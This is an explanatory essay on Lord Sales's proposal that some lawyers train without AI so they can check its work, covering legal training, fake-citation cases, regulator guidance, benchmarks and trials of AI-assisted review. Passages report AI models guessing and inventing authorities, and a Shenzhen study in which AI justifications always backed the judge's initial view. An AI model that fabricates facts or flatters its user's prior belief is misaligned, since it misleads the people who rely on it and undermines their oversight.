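# Lord Sales's proposal to train lawyers without AI so they can supervise it

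## What Lord Sales proposed, and how lawyers are trained now

Lawyers in England and Wales use artificial intelligence (AI) to search case law, sift documents and draft advice, work that firms used to give to their most junior staff. The output can be wrong, so a person has to supervise it, which means checking it, correcting it and taking responsibility for the result. In November 2026 the news site Legal Futures reported a speech in which Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, warned that people may lose the ability to check AI's work if AI does the tasks on which lawyers have always learned. He tentatively suggested that some lawyers and judges may need to train without AI.

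Lord Sales is a public lawyer by background. According to *Lord Sales*, his official UK Supreme Court biography, he joined the Bar in 1985 and in 1997 became First Treasury Junior Counsel, the barrister who argues many of the government's most important civil cases. He has sat on the Supreme Court since January 2019 and became its deputy president in January 2026. He gave the speech at a conference on AI and the legal profession at DAC Beachcroft, a commercial law firm. This account relies on *Sales* (Hilborne, 2026), a Legal Futures article of 24 November that quotes him at length but does not date the speech.

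### The argument

Lord Sales's reasoning goes in five steps.

1. Routine junior tasks produce legal work, and they also teach. A junior who reads 50 cases slowly gets a sense of which ones matter. A junior who drafts a note watches somebody more experienced pull it apart. Disclosure, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side hands over its relevant documents, shows how untidily facts come out of paper. Juniors make bad points and find out why they are bad. If all goes well they end up with professional judgement, the ability to tell which points, facts and authorities matter in a case.
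2. AI does more and more of these tasks, so firms need juniors less. A firm that cuts out expensive junior work may raise its productivity this year and, without noticing, fail to develop its own people for the next ten.
3. Judgement then fails to form in people who never did the work. It also decays in people who stop doing it, and here he had judges in mind: if machines take over their research, analysis and writing, their critical faculties will waste away.
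4. Meanwhile the legal system insists that a human check any judgment an AI drafts. It would be demanding the check while removing the training that makes anyone fit to carry it out, which he called "not a sustainable model".
5. So, "paradoxically", as AI gets better some lawyers may need to train without it, and firms may have to spend much more on the training of a smaller group.

The first step rests on Lord Sales's account of how lawyers of his own generation learned, and Hilborne reports no study behind it. His experience is good evidence that reading 50 cases taught them something. It can't show whether a beginner in 2026 could learn the same thing another way, such as by finding faults in an AI's draft while a senior lawyer watches, because nobody trained like that in the 1980s. The fifth step depends on whether they could. If there is a good substitute for the old junior work, firms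 should build it, and taking AI away from trainees would be needlessly expensive.

Getting from the fourth step to the fifth also requires assuming that people need the abilities to produce legal work in order to check it. That is plausible for some errors and much less so for others. Anyone with access to a law library can find out whether a case exists, but noticing that a draft leaves out the one authority that would have changed the answer seems to take much the same judgement Lord Sales described.

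Another way out of the problem, which Lord Sales did not take, is to give up the human check. If AI became reliable enough, losing the people able to check it would matter less. The judiciary has ruled this out for now. Scottish Legal News' *England* describes a position statement, issued by Sir Colin Birss, that allows AI to support the work of the courts but not to replace judges' decisions. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the incoming Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice, promised a "cautious but positive" approach to AI. Courts that use more AI and leave every decision to humans will need more checking, at least until the tools change a good deal, so the fourth step describes actual policy.

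### Deskilling and never-skilling

Lord Sales spoke of the "deskilling effect" of AI on junior lawyers, a phrase that covers two different problems. Deskilling, strictly, is losing a skill because a machine now does the work, as could happen to a judge who wrote judgments for fifteen years and then let software draft them for five. Never-skilling is failing to acquire a skill because a machine did the work from the start. Most of Lord Sales's concern about juniors is never-skilling, because a trainee who has never read 50 cases has never developed a sense of which ones matter.

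Deskilling is easier to detect than never-skilling. Someone who suspects it can compare lawyers' current work with their past work, and the lawyers may notice that a task has become harder. A trainee who never learned the skill has no such baseline. The trainee hands in competent-looking work from the first week, so neither the trainee nor the partner has an obvious occasion to discover the gap until the trainee has to judge something alone. The gap is also harder to fix, because a judge whose drafting has gone rusty needs only practice, while a trainee who never learned needs to be taught by someone who did. If one generation misses the skill, the next will have fewer people to learn it from.

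Never-skilling could also begin before the first job. In *On legal education*, a blog post for the Higher Education Policy Institute, Leo observes that UK law students increasingly rely on AI both to learn and to complete their assessments, and asks whether this adds to their competence or erodes it. A firm that keeps AI out of its trainees' work may find that some of them arrive without the basic skills.

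### What he had said about AI before

In a November 2019 lecture, *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence and the Law* (Sales, 2019), Lord Sales had worried about a different gap in lawyers' knowledge. He said that lawyers, himself included, understood too little about computer code to control it. He wanted a public commission of coding experts, assisted by lawyers and ethicists, to examine the programs that governments and companies use to make decisions about people. He warned that it would not be cheap, and that the main objection was that it would be "an expert elite monitoring an expert elite". He thought open procedures and published reports would reduce this danger, but that society could not escape it altogether. The objection applies at least as well to the expert cadre of 2026, because if only a few people can tell whether an AI's legal work is sound, everyone else has to take their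 word for it.

In the 2019 lecture, Sales also said that machines might one day recognise hard cases and pass them to a human, or even decide them as well as the human judges of the day, though the technology was not there yet. This is in some tension with his later speech. Anyone who takes that possibility seriously needs a reason for keeping human checkers that would still hold if machines became very accurate.

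Lord Sales gave some reasons in 2025, after lecturing for some time on automated decisions in government. *Information Law and Automated Governance* (Sales, 2023) had set out the different parts a human can play alongside an automated system, from active decision-maker to distant overseer. In *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (Sales, 2025), a speech given in Singapore in August 2025, he paired each benefit of automation with a risk. For example, a chatbot that answers citizens at any hour can look responsive while nobody is exercising any real oversight. He also discussed *Bridges*, a case about live facial recognition in which the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had broken its equality duty because it had not satisfied itself that the software was free of unacceptable racial bias. On that reasoning, a public body has to investigate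 its tools rather than simply trust them.

The closest forerunner of the DAC Beachcroft speech was *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture to government lawyers three months after Singapore. Citing the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, Sales warned of "judgmental atrophy" in officials who rely on an algorithm's forecast. He suggested that an official to whom Parliament has given a discretion could lawfully use an automated system if the oversight was meaningful rather than token, the official had considered all the relevant data, and the official had the authority and competence to change the decision. He wanted a human involved for reasons beyond accuracy: people value being heard by another person, they can break with their past behaviour in ways a statistical model would not predict, and unusual cases need somebody able to depart from the rule.

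That lecture treats competence as a condition that the official either meets or fails, while the 2026 speech is about how people become competent. The speech also moves from officials to lawyers and judges. This matters because a court can overrule an official who rubber-stamps an algorithm's decision, but if judges have lost the same abilities, there may be nobody left who can notice that the decision was wrong.

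### Three proposals under one headline

Lord Sales said that there "may need to be protected parts" of lawyers' education and later training, where they would have to do their own research, analysis, drafting and reasoning. He added that firms "may need to" pick out a smaller cadre, and that the same "may apply" to judges. He hedged these proposals, though he was blunt about the danger. The instruction at the top of Legal Futures' report, to train the lawyers of the future without AI, goes further than his quoted remarks, which don't call for keeping AI out of legal training as a whole. "Parts" implies that AI would remain in the rest. He didn't specify how long the protected training would last, at what stage it would happen or which regulator would enforce it.

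He also ran together three proposals that can stand apart.

The proposal could mean AI-free training in the ordinary sense, with periods of study or work in which learners must do without the tools. The speech, as reported, leaves open who would go through it. It could be every student and trainee, much as schools make every child learn arithmetic before allowing a calculator. Universities, law schools and professional regulators could then introduce it without selecting anyone. It could also be only future supervisors, a narrower reading supported by the phrase "some lawyers" in Legal Futures' paraphrase.

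Lord Sales also proposed investing more heavily in a few lawyers. Employers would decide whom to select and how much to spend, and they could do this without removing AI. A firm could choose six trainees out of sixty, give each of them a senior partner's time every week, and let them use AI all day. Lord Sales linked this investment to his forecast that the profession may need fewer people for the same amount of work, so employers would have fewer lawyers but spend more on each.

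Lord Sales's last proposal is more intensive training for judges. He described a risk that they would lose a skill they already have. Protected time for sitting judges to research and write is more like a pilot's hours of manual flying than a first-year law course.

A person could accept any of these proposals and reject the others, and evidence for one may not support the rest. An experiment in which students learn more without AI would support AI-free study, but it wouldn't show that a firm should concentrate its money on six people. The first two proposals are also hard to combine in practice. A firm that wants to give AI-free training only to its future supervisors has to choose them at the start, before they have done the work that would show who has good judgement. If it waits until they have done that work, it has to put everyone through the AI-free stage and loses much of the saving.

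Other senior judges agree that legal education has to change, though not all of them start from the lawyer's job of supervising AI. In April 2026 Sir Geoffrey Vos, then Master of the Rolls, addressed the Association of Law Teachers at Exeter University. In *Lawyers and Legal Education in the Machine Age*, Vos (2026) described the justice system as being at a turning point, and Legal Futures' *Vos* reports that he called for a complete rethink of how young lawyers prepare for practice. He expected clients to have their own access to the law through AI tools, much of it free, and to value lawyers for the guidance and insight with which they explain what the tools produce. Lawyers need to understand an answer to explain it to a client, but to supervise AI they must also be able to say when an answer is wrong, which is the ability Lord Sales fears they will lose.

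### Where junior work falls in a legal career

The effect of AI-free training would depend on where lawyers learn now. The legal profession in England and Wales has two main branches. Solicitors advise clients, draft documents and run cases, mostly in firms. Barristers specialise in arguing in court and writing opinions on difficult points of law, and most are self-employed members of shared offices called chambers.

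Someone who wants to become a solicitor normally needs a degree in any subject, or an equivalent qualification or experience, and then has to pass the Solicitors Qualifying Examination (SQE), the central exam that the Solicitors Regulation Authority introduced in 2021. The first stage, SQE1, tests legal knowledge with multiple-choice papers. The second, SQE2, sets practical tasks in client interviewing, advocacy, case analysis, research, writing and drafting. Candidates also need two years of qualifying work experience, which they can split among up to four organisations, and must satisfy the regulator about their character. School-leavers can take a longer route, an apprenticeship of about six years that combines paid work with study and leads to the same exam. Legal Cheek's *Barrister says that AI will completely destroy the legal profession* (2025) notes that such apprenticeships have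 been growing.

Most of Lord Sales's examples concern work done during qualifying work experience or in the first few years after it. In a large firm, a trainee typically spends six months in each of four departments, reading documents for disclosure, summarising cases and writing first drafts. An apprentice starts such work at about eighteen. The regulator does not prescribe any of these tasks. It requires the work to involve real legal services and give the trainee a chance to develop some of the competences of a solicitor. The solicitor who signs it off confirms that the trainee had this chance, not that the trainee is competent. A firm could therefore hand all its document review and first drafts to AI, give trainees other legal work, and stay within the rules. The exam would still test some research and drafting, but a few days of assessment can't replace two years of detailed criticism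 of a trainee's notes.

Barristers begin with a law degree, or another degree and a conversion course, and then take a vocational Bar course that teaches advocacy, drafting and procedure. They then do a pupillage, usually twelve months of work under an experienced barrister. For the first six months, pupils mostly follow their supervisor's cases, researching points and drafting papers for the supervisor to criticise. In the second six months, they can take small cases of their own. Pupillage is how Lord Sales's own branch of the profession trains, and it is the closest match to what he described, because one person reads the pupil's draft closely and says what is wrong with it. It is also easier to protect from AI than work in a firm, since the pupil is often drafting something the supervisor will write anyway. The client doesn't pay for the pupil's version, so nobody loses money if it takes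 four days.

The protection largely ends after pupillage. A new barrister earns fees case by case and competes on speed and price, so has a strong incentive to use the fastest tool available. Lord Sales suggested that law firms pick out a cadre and invest in it, but self-employed barristers have no employer to do this. Chambers, the four Inns of Court (the societies to which all barristers belong) or the state would have to sponsor it instead.

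The Judicial Appointments Commission selects judges in England and Wales from people who already have legal careers, so the judiciary has no junior grade in this sense. France and some other countries instead train judges from graduation. For most posts in England and Wales, the law requires at least five or seven years' experience after qualification. Many judges begin by sitting part-time while they continue to practise. The Judicial College then teaches them how to run a hearing, direct a jury or pass sentence. It does not teach them to read cases or weigh an argument from scratch, because it can assume they learned this in practice.

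Extra training for judges could therefore slow their deskilling, but it would come too late to prevent never-skilling, which would have happened years earlier in a firm or in chambers. Lord Sales, for example, joined the Bar in 1985, first sat as a part-time judge in 1999 and reached the High Court in 2008. On the same timetable, a barrister who joins in 2026 would first sit in 2040 and reach the High Court in 2049.

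## What a lawyer supervising AI must be able to do

Checking an AI system's legal work means answering several questions, some of which need far more legal skill than others. Suppose a supplier delivers a machine three weeks late, under a contract that charges it £10,000 for each day of delay. The supplier's solicitor asks an AI system for a note on whether the supplier has to pay. The note contains an argument that the charge is a penalty, which English courts will not enforce, and a citation to *Dunlop v New Garage*, a 1915 House of Lords case about tyres. The supervisor must now answer five questions.

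1. Does the case exist? It does, and a clerk with a legal database can confirm that in a minute. So can a program.
2. Does the case support the claim? The note may describe *Dunlop* as a case in which the Lords struck down a fixed charge. In fact they upheld it. Anybody who can follow a judgment would discover this by reading it, and a program can at least test whether a quoted sentence appears in the text.
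3. Is a contrary authority missing? In 2015 the Supreme Court rewrote the law of penalties in *Cavendish Square v Makdessi*. Judges now ask whether a charge is out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest in getting what it was promised. A citator, a program that lists the later cases citing an earlier one, would expose this omission, because the 2015 judges discussed *Dunlop* at length. It would not turn up a relevant case from a line of authority that never mentions *Dunlop*.
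4. Does the note apply the rule correctly to these facts? A charge of £10,000 a day may be excessive if the machine was a spare, and quite reasonable if a factory stood idle without it. Somebody has to realise that this matters and then find out which it was.
5. Is this the right point to take? If the buyer held up the work by changing its drawings, the supplier may owe nothing for those days, whatever the law of penalties. Or the supplier may care more about next year's order than about winning.

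A clerk or a program can check that a case exists, and can do much of the work of checking that it supports the claim. The other three questions need professional judgement. A database can confirm that *Dunlop* exists, but nothing comparable can confirm that a list of authorities is complete or that penalties are the supplier's best point. Current AI systems will suggest contrary authorities, apply rules to facts and propose a different strategy, often well, but the only way to check their answers is to get another opinion. A second AI can give one, but it may make the same mistake, and somebody still has to choose between the two when they disagree.

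Lawyers can learn to use a database without AI-free training, so the case for that training depends on the questions that need judgement.

### Failing the easiest check

Lawyers nevertheless keep failing the check that needs the least skill, confirming that the cases and passages they cite exist. On 6 June 2025, in the High Court's *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025), Dame Victoria Sharp and Mr Justice Johnson dealt with two sets of lawyers who had relied on fabricated citations. *Ayinde* was a judicial review, a challenge to the lawfulness of a public body's conduct, brought against a London council. The claimant's lawyers cited five fake authorities. Regan (2025), in *The insider*, noted that there was no accepted explanation of where the five came from, though AI was suspected.

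In *Al-Haroun*, a claim against a bank, the solicitor relied on legal research that his client had done using AI. Of the 45 authorities put before the court, 18 did not exist. *Law and error*, a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, also mentions fictional quotations, and false material in both witness statements and legal argument. A supervisor who checked only that each case existed would have missed some of these errors.

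The judges decided against contempt proceedings, according to New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025). But they told heads of chambers and partners in law firms to take "practical and effective measures" to make sure everyone understands their duties when using AI, and warned that courts would ask in future whether they had.

An hour with a legal database would have exposed every one of the fake cases, but the lawyers weren't in the habit of looking cases up. Training without AI might instil that habit, since trainees who have to find each case themselves can hardly cite one without opening it. A firm could also get most of the benefit by requiring a second person to look up every authority in a document before it is filed.

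A check by a second person only works if that person carries it out. The Law Society of Ireland's *Solicitors under probe after false citations* describes a 2026 case in the Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals. A solicitor was supposed to check a claim form before signing it, but the form he signed contained several false or irrelevant authorities. He told the tribunal that a part-time trainee had drafted the grounds and had not verified the references.

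The problem also affects large commercial firms. Cox (2026), in *'Shocked it has taken them so long'*, links the regulator's decision to act to AI missteps at firms including Pinsent Masons and Sullivan & Cromwell. The Law Gazette reported that the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026. That is a tiny number for the whole profession, but it includes only what somebody noticed and reported, and a non-existent case is much easier to notice than a missing argument.

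### What the regulator expects of supervisors

The SRA published its warning notice, *Misuse of AI*, on 17 August 2026. It explains how existing rules apply and creates no new ones. Solicitors who use AI remain accountable for what they produce with it, and blaming the AI is no defence. Anyone who fails to have proper regard to the notice risks disciplinary action.

The SRA wants solicitors to be sure that every authority in a document that goes to court is genuine, has a verifiable citation, is relevant and advances the argument. The first two requirements concern whether the case exists, while the last two require the supervisor to judge whether the case supports the claim and, to some extent, whether the rule fits the facts.

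A solicitor who supervises others remains accountable for their work, must supervise it effectively, and must ensure that they are competent and keep their knowledge up to date. If false citations reach a court because nobody reviewed the draft properly, the supervisor may be in breach along with the junior who wrote it. Firms must also have effective systems for supervising client matters, and each firm's compliance officer must take reasonable steps to ensure that people follow the rules.

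Two of these rules depend on the kind of training that Lord Sales thinks is disappearing. Solicitors must tell the court about relevant cases "of which you are aware". A solicitor who relies on an AI's incomplete research and does not know about a case it missed has not broken this rule, though the general duty to provide a competent service still applies. The court hears about a case unfavourable to the client only if somebody working on the matter knows enough law to be aware of it.

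The other rule is that at least one person supervising a firm's regulated work must have practised as a lawyer for three years. The SRA doesn't require this of every supervisor, but says they should all have appropriate experience. Until recently, three years in practice was a fair sign that a lawyer had done a good deal of research and drafting. By 2030, a lawyer could have practised for three years and left nearly all of that work to AI.

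### How often AI guesses

How much a supervisor has to worry about invented facts depends on the model. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, asks them factual questions in six fields, including law, and calculates how often each model guesses when it lacks the answer. The company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November, gave rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at the maximum effort setting. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published three weeks earlier, gave rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, also from Google.

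These percentages are easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the web page for the test, gives the definition:

guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The guessing rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, so Astra's rate of 59% does not mean that it gets 59% of all questions wrong. Even the top scorer and best-informed model on the test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, has a high rate. It answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its description implies, Fable gets about 12 questions in every 100 wrong and gives a partial answer or none to the other nine. Its guessing rate is then 12 out of 21, or about 57%. A low rate doesn't mean that a model is knowledgeable, either, since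 LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating, Cameron and colleagues, 2025) also differs from legal practice because it tests models without documents or search tools. A legal research product that searches a database of real judgments ought to invent fewer cases than a model working from memory, but we can't tell from the guessing rate how many fewer.

A model's tendency to guess affects how a supervisor should spend their time. If the model usually indicates when it lacks an answer, the supervisor can start with those places. If it instead guesses more than half the time, the supervisor gets little warning, and the invented answers look much like the correct ones. The supervisor then has to check everything or know the subject well enough to sense which answers are likely to be wrong.

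Artificial Analysis also tests AI on complete pieces of legal work, using 120 tasks from the legal AI company Harvey that cover 24 practice areas. Work that meets every marking criterion still gets no credit if it contains one material fabrication. A judge would probably take a similar view of an otherwise excellent argument that cited one fake case.

### Checkers with and without AI

A trial at Stanford University suggests that, for at least one kind of checking, people do better when they can see the AI's answer than when they read the documents without it, even though AI can easily mislead them.

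It concerned default judgments, which a court gives when the defendant never responds to the claim. Only 6% of defendants respond in debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, so in nearly all of these cases nobody argues the defendant's side, and the court's staff are the main safeguard. They review as many as 30,000 requests a year and have about four minutes to check each one against more than a dozen legal requirements.

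In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) first audited 188 cases in which a company had bought old debts, sued the debtor and won by default. Three law students reviewed each case file using detailed guidelines, and the majority view counted as the right answer. In 4% of the cases, a major defect, such as a claim brought too late, should have prevented the judgment. In 10%, the court should have awarded less, and 32% contained errors that the company should have had to correct before getting judgment. The researchers had sampled 92 of the cases from requests for judgment, regardless of the outcome. The court had granted all 92, although six had major defects.

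The researchers then built an assistant on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that was well behind the leading models by late 2026. For each requirement, the assistant picks out quotations and tables from the file, and a program confirms that they appear there. The model then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation and a link to the passage.

Sixty-six law students took part in the trial. They received 80 minutes of training, which a court attorney had helped to design, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant, in separate rooms. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Both groups had the same checklist and the original files.

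Accuracy on the average requirement was 5.3 percentage points higher for students with the assistant, up from about 88% to about 94%, a relative gain of 6.0%. They therefore made a little over half as many mistakes. They also took 25.9% less time, or about 13 seconds less per requirement.

The clearest gains came where students had to search many pages for one fact. Errors fell by 62% on the size of the debt when the original lender wrote it off, by 48% on the debtor's last known address and by 47% on the date of the last payment, which determines whether the claim is in time. They also fell by 44% on the chain of companies that had owned the debt, a question that takes more reasoning, but that result could be due to chance. Accuracy hardly changed on the question of whether the company had asked for more than it originally claimed. Assisted students caught about 17 of the 18 real discrepancies,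 compared with 11 for unassisted students, but they also rejected more requests that had no discrepancy.

On most requirements, Worledge and colleagues found a few cases where an assisted student had accepted a wrong recommendation from the assistant and an unassisted student had got the same item right. Still, the assisted students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and they gained more by accepting its good recommendations than they lost by accepting its bad ones.

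For this task, the best checker had help from AI. That does little to undermine Lord Sales's proposal, because he was talking about how lawyers learn, and a lawyer who learned without AI can still use it to check work. The trial compared students with and without the assistant, but did not compare different ways of training them.

It also left out most of the difficult questions. Judges, lawyers and academics had decided in advance which seven requirements mattered, so no student had to notice that an eighth was missing or ask whether the court should be looking at something else. In the example of the late machine, their task was like opening *Dunlop* to see what the Lords decided. The students were also new to the work, had more than twice as long as the court's staff, and used the assistant for only a few hours. Reliance on the assistant might grow over months. The researchers are planning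 a year-long study with the court that may show whether it does.

### When people stop checking

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough, depends partly on how the machine presents the answer. In earlier experiments reviewed by Worledge and colleagues, people accepted more wrong answers when a system explained its answers in free prose. Explanations that lead people to the evidence can reduce the problem. In another experiment, with 206 law students, AI that highlighted passages in a legal complaint cut the time for a task by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone saved no time and improved nothing. A firm choosing tools for its supervisors should probably consider how a tool presents its answers at least as carefully as how capable its model is.

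Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, are more worried about hard cases. In one of their examples, Kevin Newsom, an American appeals judge, had to decide whether an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He spent hours on the question, found the dictionaries unhelpful and consulted chatbots. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that judges may turn to AI mostly when they are unsure, which may also be when it is most likely to fail. This is a hypothesis, and one example can't establish it. If it is correct, figures for AI's average accuracy will overstate its accuracy for judges, because they will use it on harder questions than average.

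They also cite a study by Liu and Li of a court in Shenzhen, China, where judges decided who should win and then asked an AI to write the justification. The AI's arguments always supported the judge's first view, so a judge could easily overlook errors that favoured that view. Telling judges to read more carefully may not help much, because they are reading a well-written case for something they already believe.

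One protection is for the supervisor to work out a rough answer before looking at the AI's, and then examine the differences. This requires the skill to reach an answer alone. It also takes time, so it is better suited to the two or three points that decide a case than to every paragraph of a long document.

### Susskind's objection

Richard Susskind, who has written about law and technology for some 45 years, predicts that by the early 2030s AI systems will be reliable for most practical purposes and most will no longer need a human supervisor (Rose 2026, *Susskind*). He also says that a human in the loop "will more likely diminish than improve performance".

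That last claim is the most damaging to Lord Sales, and a simple example shows how it could be true. If a supervisor catches 60% of an AI's errors but mistakenly spoils 2% of its correct work, the benefit to clients depends on how often the AI is wrong. When the AI gets ten documents in every 100 wrong, the supervisor repairs six and spoils about two, so clients are better off. When it gets only one in 100 wrong, the supervisor repairs 0.6 of a document on average and still spoils about two. With these invented numbers, supervision does more harm than good once the AI's error rate drops below about 3%. Whatever the exact threshold, supervisors have to keep improving as AI improves if they are to do more good than harm.

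In the Los Angeles trial, the assistant alone was more accurate than the unassisted students on all seven requirements. Students using the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of them, though the difference could be due to chance, and slightly worse on the seventh, at 91% against 93%. Nielsen and colleagues cite a study by Angelova and colleagues in which only about one judge in ten outperformed a tool for predicting reoffending. If the other judges overrule the tool whenever they disagree with it, they will on the whole make the predictions worse.

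Susskind thinks that lawyers' usual answer, that a machine cannot exercise judgement, confuses a process with its outcome. He compares it to asking whether submarines can swim. He argues that people use judgement to handle uncertainty, and that AI handles uncertainty too, using far more data than any lawyer's personal experience provides. He seems to be right that most clients care mainly about the outcome. The supplier with the late machine wants to know whether to argue about penalties. If an AI gives the right answer more often than a solicitor does, it matters little to the supplier that nobody exercised judgement in the human sense.

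The timing is also awkward for Lord Sales's proposal. A student who begins a three-year law degree in autumn 2027 would finish in 2030, complete two years of qualifying work experience in 2032 and have three years in practice in 2035. On Susskind's forecast, most of the need for supervisors would have gone just before the first lawyers trained without AI from the start were ready to supervise.

Nobody can know in 2026 whether that forecast is right. AI systems have quickly become less prone to inventing facts. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had cut the guessing rate from 92% to 51% on an earlier version of the test, and Google's best figure is now 4%. Fabricated citations may well become rare on Susskind's timetable. It is much harder to measure whether an AI has missed an authority or chosen the wrong point, so it is also much harder to predict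 when those errors will stop.

But suppose he is right about accuracy. One reply is that somebody must still be accountable. In Legal Futures' *AI can do the work but it cannot inherit the lawyer's duty* (2026), the futurologist Rocky Scopelliti points out that a lawyer can explain a decision, defend it, reconsider it and face discipline for it, and that an AI system can't meaningfully do any of this. This reply would hold even if the AI made fewer mistakes than the lawyer.

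But accountability alone doesn't require much skill, since any qualified solicitor can sign a document. Scopelliti calls this the human rubber-stamp problem, because a signature identifies who approved the work but not who did the reasoning. The argument for training needs a further premise, that it is unfair and not very useful to punish people for missing errors they had no means of seeing. That premise seems reasonable, but it could equally support a different rule, under which the firm or the company that sells the AI pays for the AI's errors and the solicitor is not assumed to have been able to catch them.

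The reply based on legitimacy applies mainly to judges. Nielsen and colleagues quote legal scholars who argue that a judgment gets its authority from the social practices around it, not just from resembling a reasoned opinion. Lord Sales made a related point in 2025 when he said that people value being heard by another person. This reply doesn't depend on accuracy either. A defendant facing prison might want a human to decide, even knowing that a machine would err less often. Susskind partly concedes this, accepting that criminal law might be different if society regards human involvement as intrinsically important.

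Legitimacy gives judges a reason to keep up their skills. A judge who can't reason through a case without AI, and who adopts the reasons it supplies, gives the parties only the appearance of a hearing. But legitimacy is not a reason to train solicitors to check supply contracts, because hardly anyone minds whether a human has deliberated over a delivery clause.

Lord Sales's supporters can also answer Susskind on accuracy by pointing to the danger of rare, serious errors. The arithmetic above treated every error as equally bad. If the supervisor adds a clumsy paragraph to each of the two spoiled documents but catches an error that would have made a family lose its home, supervision is worth paying for even though it lowers the proportion of documents that are right.

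The supervisor does have to catch that error, which is harder because such errors are rare. Scopelliti suggests that the greatest risk may shift from trusting AI when it is wrong to trusting it because it is usually right. Someone who has approved 400 sound documents in a row is less likely to notice an error in the next. Firms could reduce the problem by sending people only the work where a mistake would be disastrous and leaving the rest to AI. Susskind accepts that clients might still seek out the finest lawyers in critical situations, and those lawyers would resemble Lord Sales's smaller, better-trained group. The two men would then differ mainly over how large the group should be and how long anyone will need it.

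## How many lawyers will be needed, and who pays to train them

Hilborne reports that Lord Sales said far fewer lawyers may be needed for "the same quantity of legal work". But if AI makes legal work cheaper, clients will probably buy more of it, and the profession will shrink only if the extra work doesn't offset the labour AI saves.

Some invented numbers show how much is enough. Suppose 100 lawyers do all the work in some field, and AI cuts the hours each matter takes by 40%. The same work now needs 60 lawyers. If clients bring 20% more matters, it needs 72. The number of matters has to grow by two thirds before all 100 are busy again. The general formula is:

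lawyers needed = 100 × (1 − h) × (1 + g)

Here h is the share of hours that AI saves on each matter, and g is the growth in the number of matters. All 100 lawyers stay busy when g = h ÷ (1 − h), so the number of matters must grow by 25% to offset a 20% saving and by 150% to offset a 60% saving.

If hourly rates stay the same and firms pass on the whole saving, all 100 keep their jobs only if clients' total spending on lawyers doesn't fall. Some clients might spend as much as before, and a tenant who could never afford a solicitor may hire one at 60% of the old price. But a company that makes five acquisitions a year is unlikely to make eight because its lawyers got cheaper.

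### How much time AI saves

The 40% is an assumption, though trials suggest it is reasonable for some work. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, ran a randomised trial in which senior law students did six legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with the 2024 version of Vincent AI, a legal research tool, or with no AI. On five of the six tasks, the tools raised productivity by 50% to 130%. If all that gain went into speed, a task would take 33% to 57% less time.

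Some of the gain probably went into quality, which also improved. If AI halves the time for drafting tasks that make up 60% of a matter, but phone calls, negotiations and hearings take as long as before, the whole matter takes only 30% less time. But o1-preview dates from September 2024, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable. The saving on a whole matter could now be well above or below 40%, and a trial of separate tasks can't measure it.

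Supervising AI adds back some of the hours it saves, though AI speeds up supervision too, by about a quarter in the 2026 Los Angeles trial with GPT-4.1. But the size of Lord Sales's expert cadre depends mostly on how carefully the legal system wants its members to check each document, and it can't be estimated until someone decides how long each check should take. At four minutes each, the Los Angeles court's 30,000 requests a year take 2,000 hours to check, little more than one full-time job. At ten minutes each, they would take 5,000 hours, or about three jobs.

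### The profession is still growing

England and Wales had 176,440 practising solicitors in April 2026, 3.1% more than a year earlier, according to the Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Population of solicitors in England and Wales*. The number has grown by about 3.2% a year since April 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, compared with about 2% a year over the previous decade. There were also 18,491 practising barristers in December 2025, the highest total in the Bar Standards Board's *Practising barristers* series.

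These totals would be among the last figures to show any effect from AI. The Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Breakdown of routes to admission* shows that 9,698 people became solicitors in the year to September 2025, almost the same number as the year before. The number of practising solicitors grows by only about 5,300 a year, which implies that about 4,400 a year leave practice or never start. If admissions halved and that 4,400 stayed the same, the profession would still grow slightly, so a shortage of juniors could go on for years without showing in the total.

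Recruitment is a better early sign, and it is mixed. In September 2026 Legal Cheek reported that the total number of yearly training places at 109 firms had fallen by 1.7% from the previous year. Twenty-five firms had raised their numbers, 24 had cut them and 60 had made no change.

| Firm | Places in the 2026 list | Places in the 2027 list |
|---|---|---|
| Linklaters | 100 | 60 |
| Freshfields | 85 | 70 |
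| Addleshaw Goddard | 70 | 60 |
| Pinsent Masons | 68 | 54 |
| Kennedys | 31 | 16 |
| Clifford Chance | 100 | 100 |
| DAC Beachcroft | 20 | 20 |
| CMS | 70 | 79 |
| Express Solicitors | 40 | 60 |
| Birketts | 30 | 41 |
| TLT | 27 | 37 |
| Gibson Dunn | 15 | 25 |
| All 109 firms | 2,593 | 2,549 |

Legal Cheek's figures for Linklaters don't support its claim that the large cuts are mainly due to solicitor apprenticeships. The firm takes about six school-leavers a year, so it will have roughly 40 apprentices at any time once the scheme is full. Cutting 40 two-year traineeships a year removes about 80 trainees at any time. The apprentices therefore replace at most half of the lost labour, and they make up for only about six of the 40 new solicitors lost each year. Linklaters said only that its intake varies with its needs.

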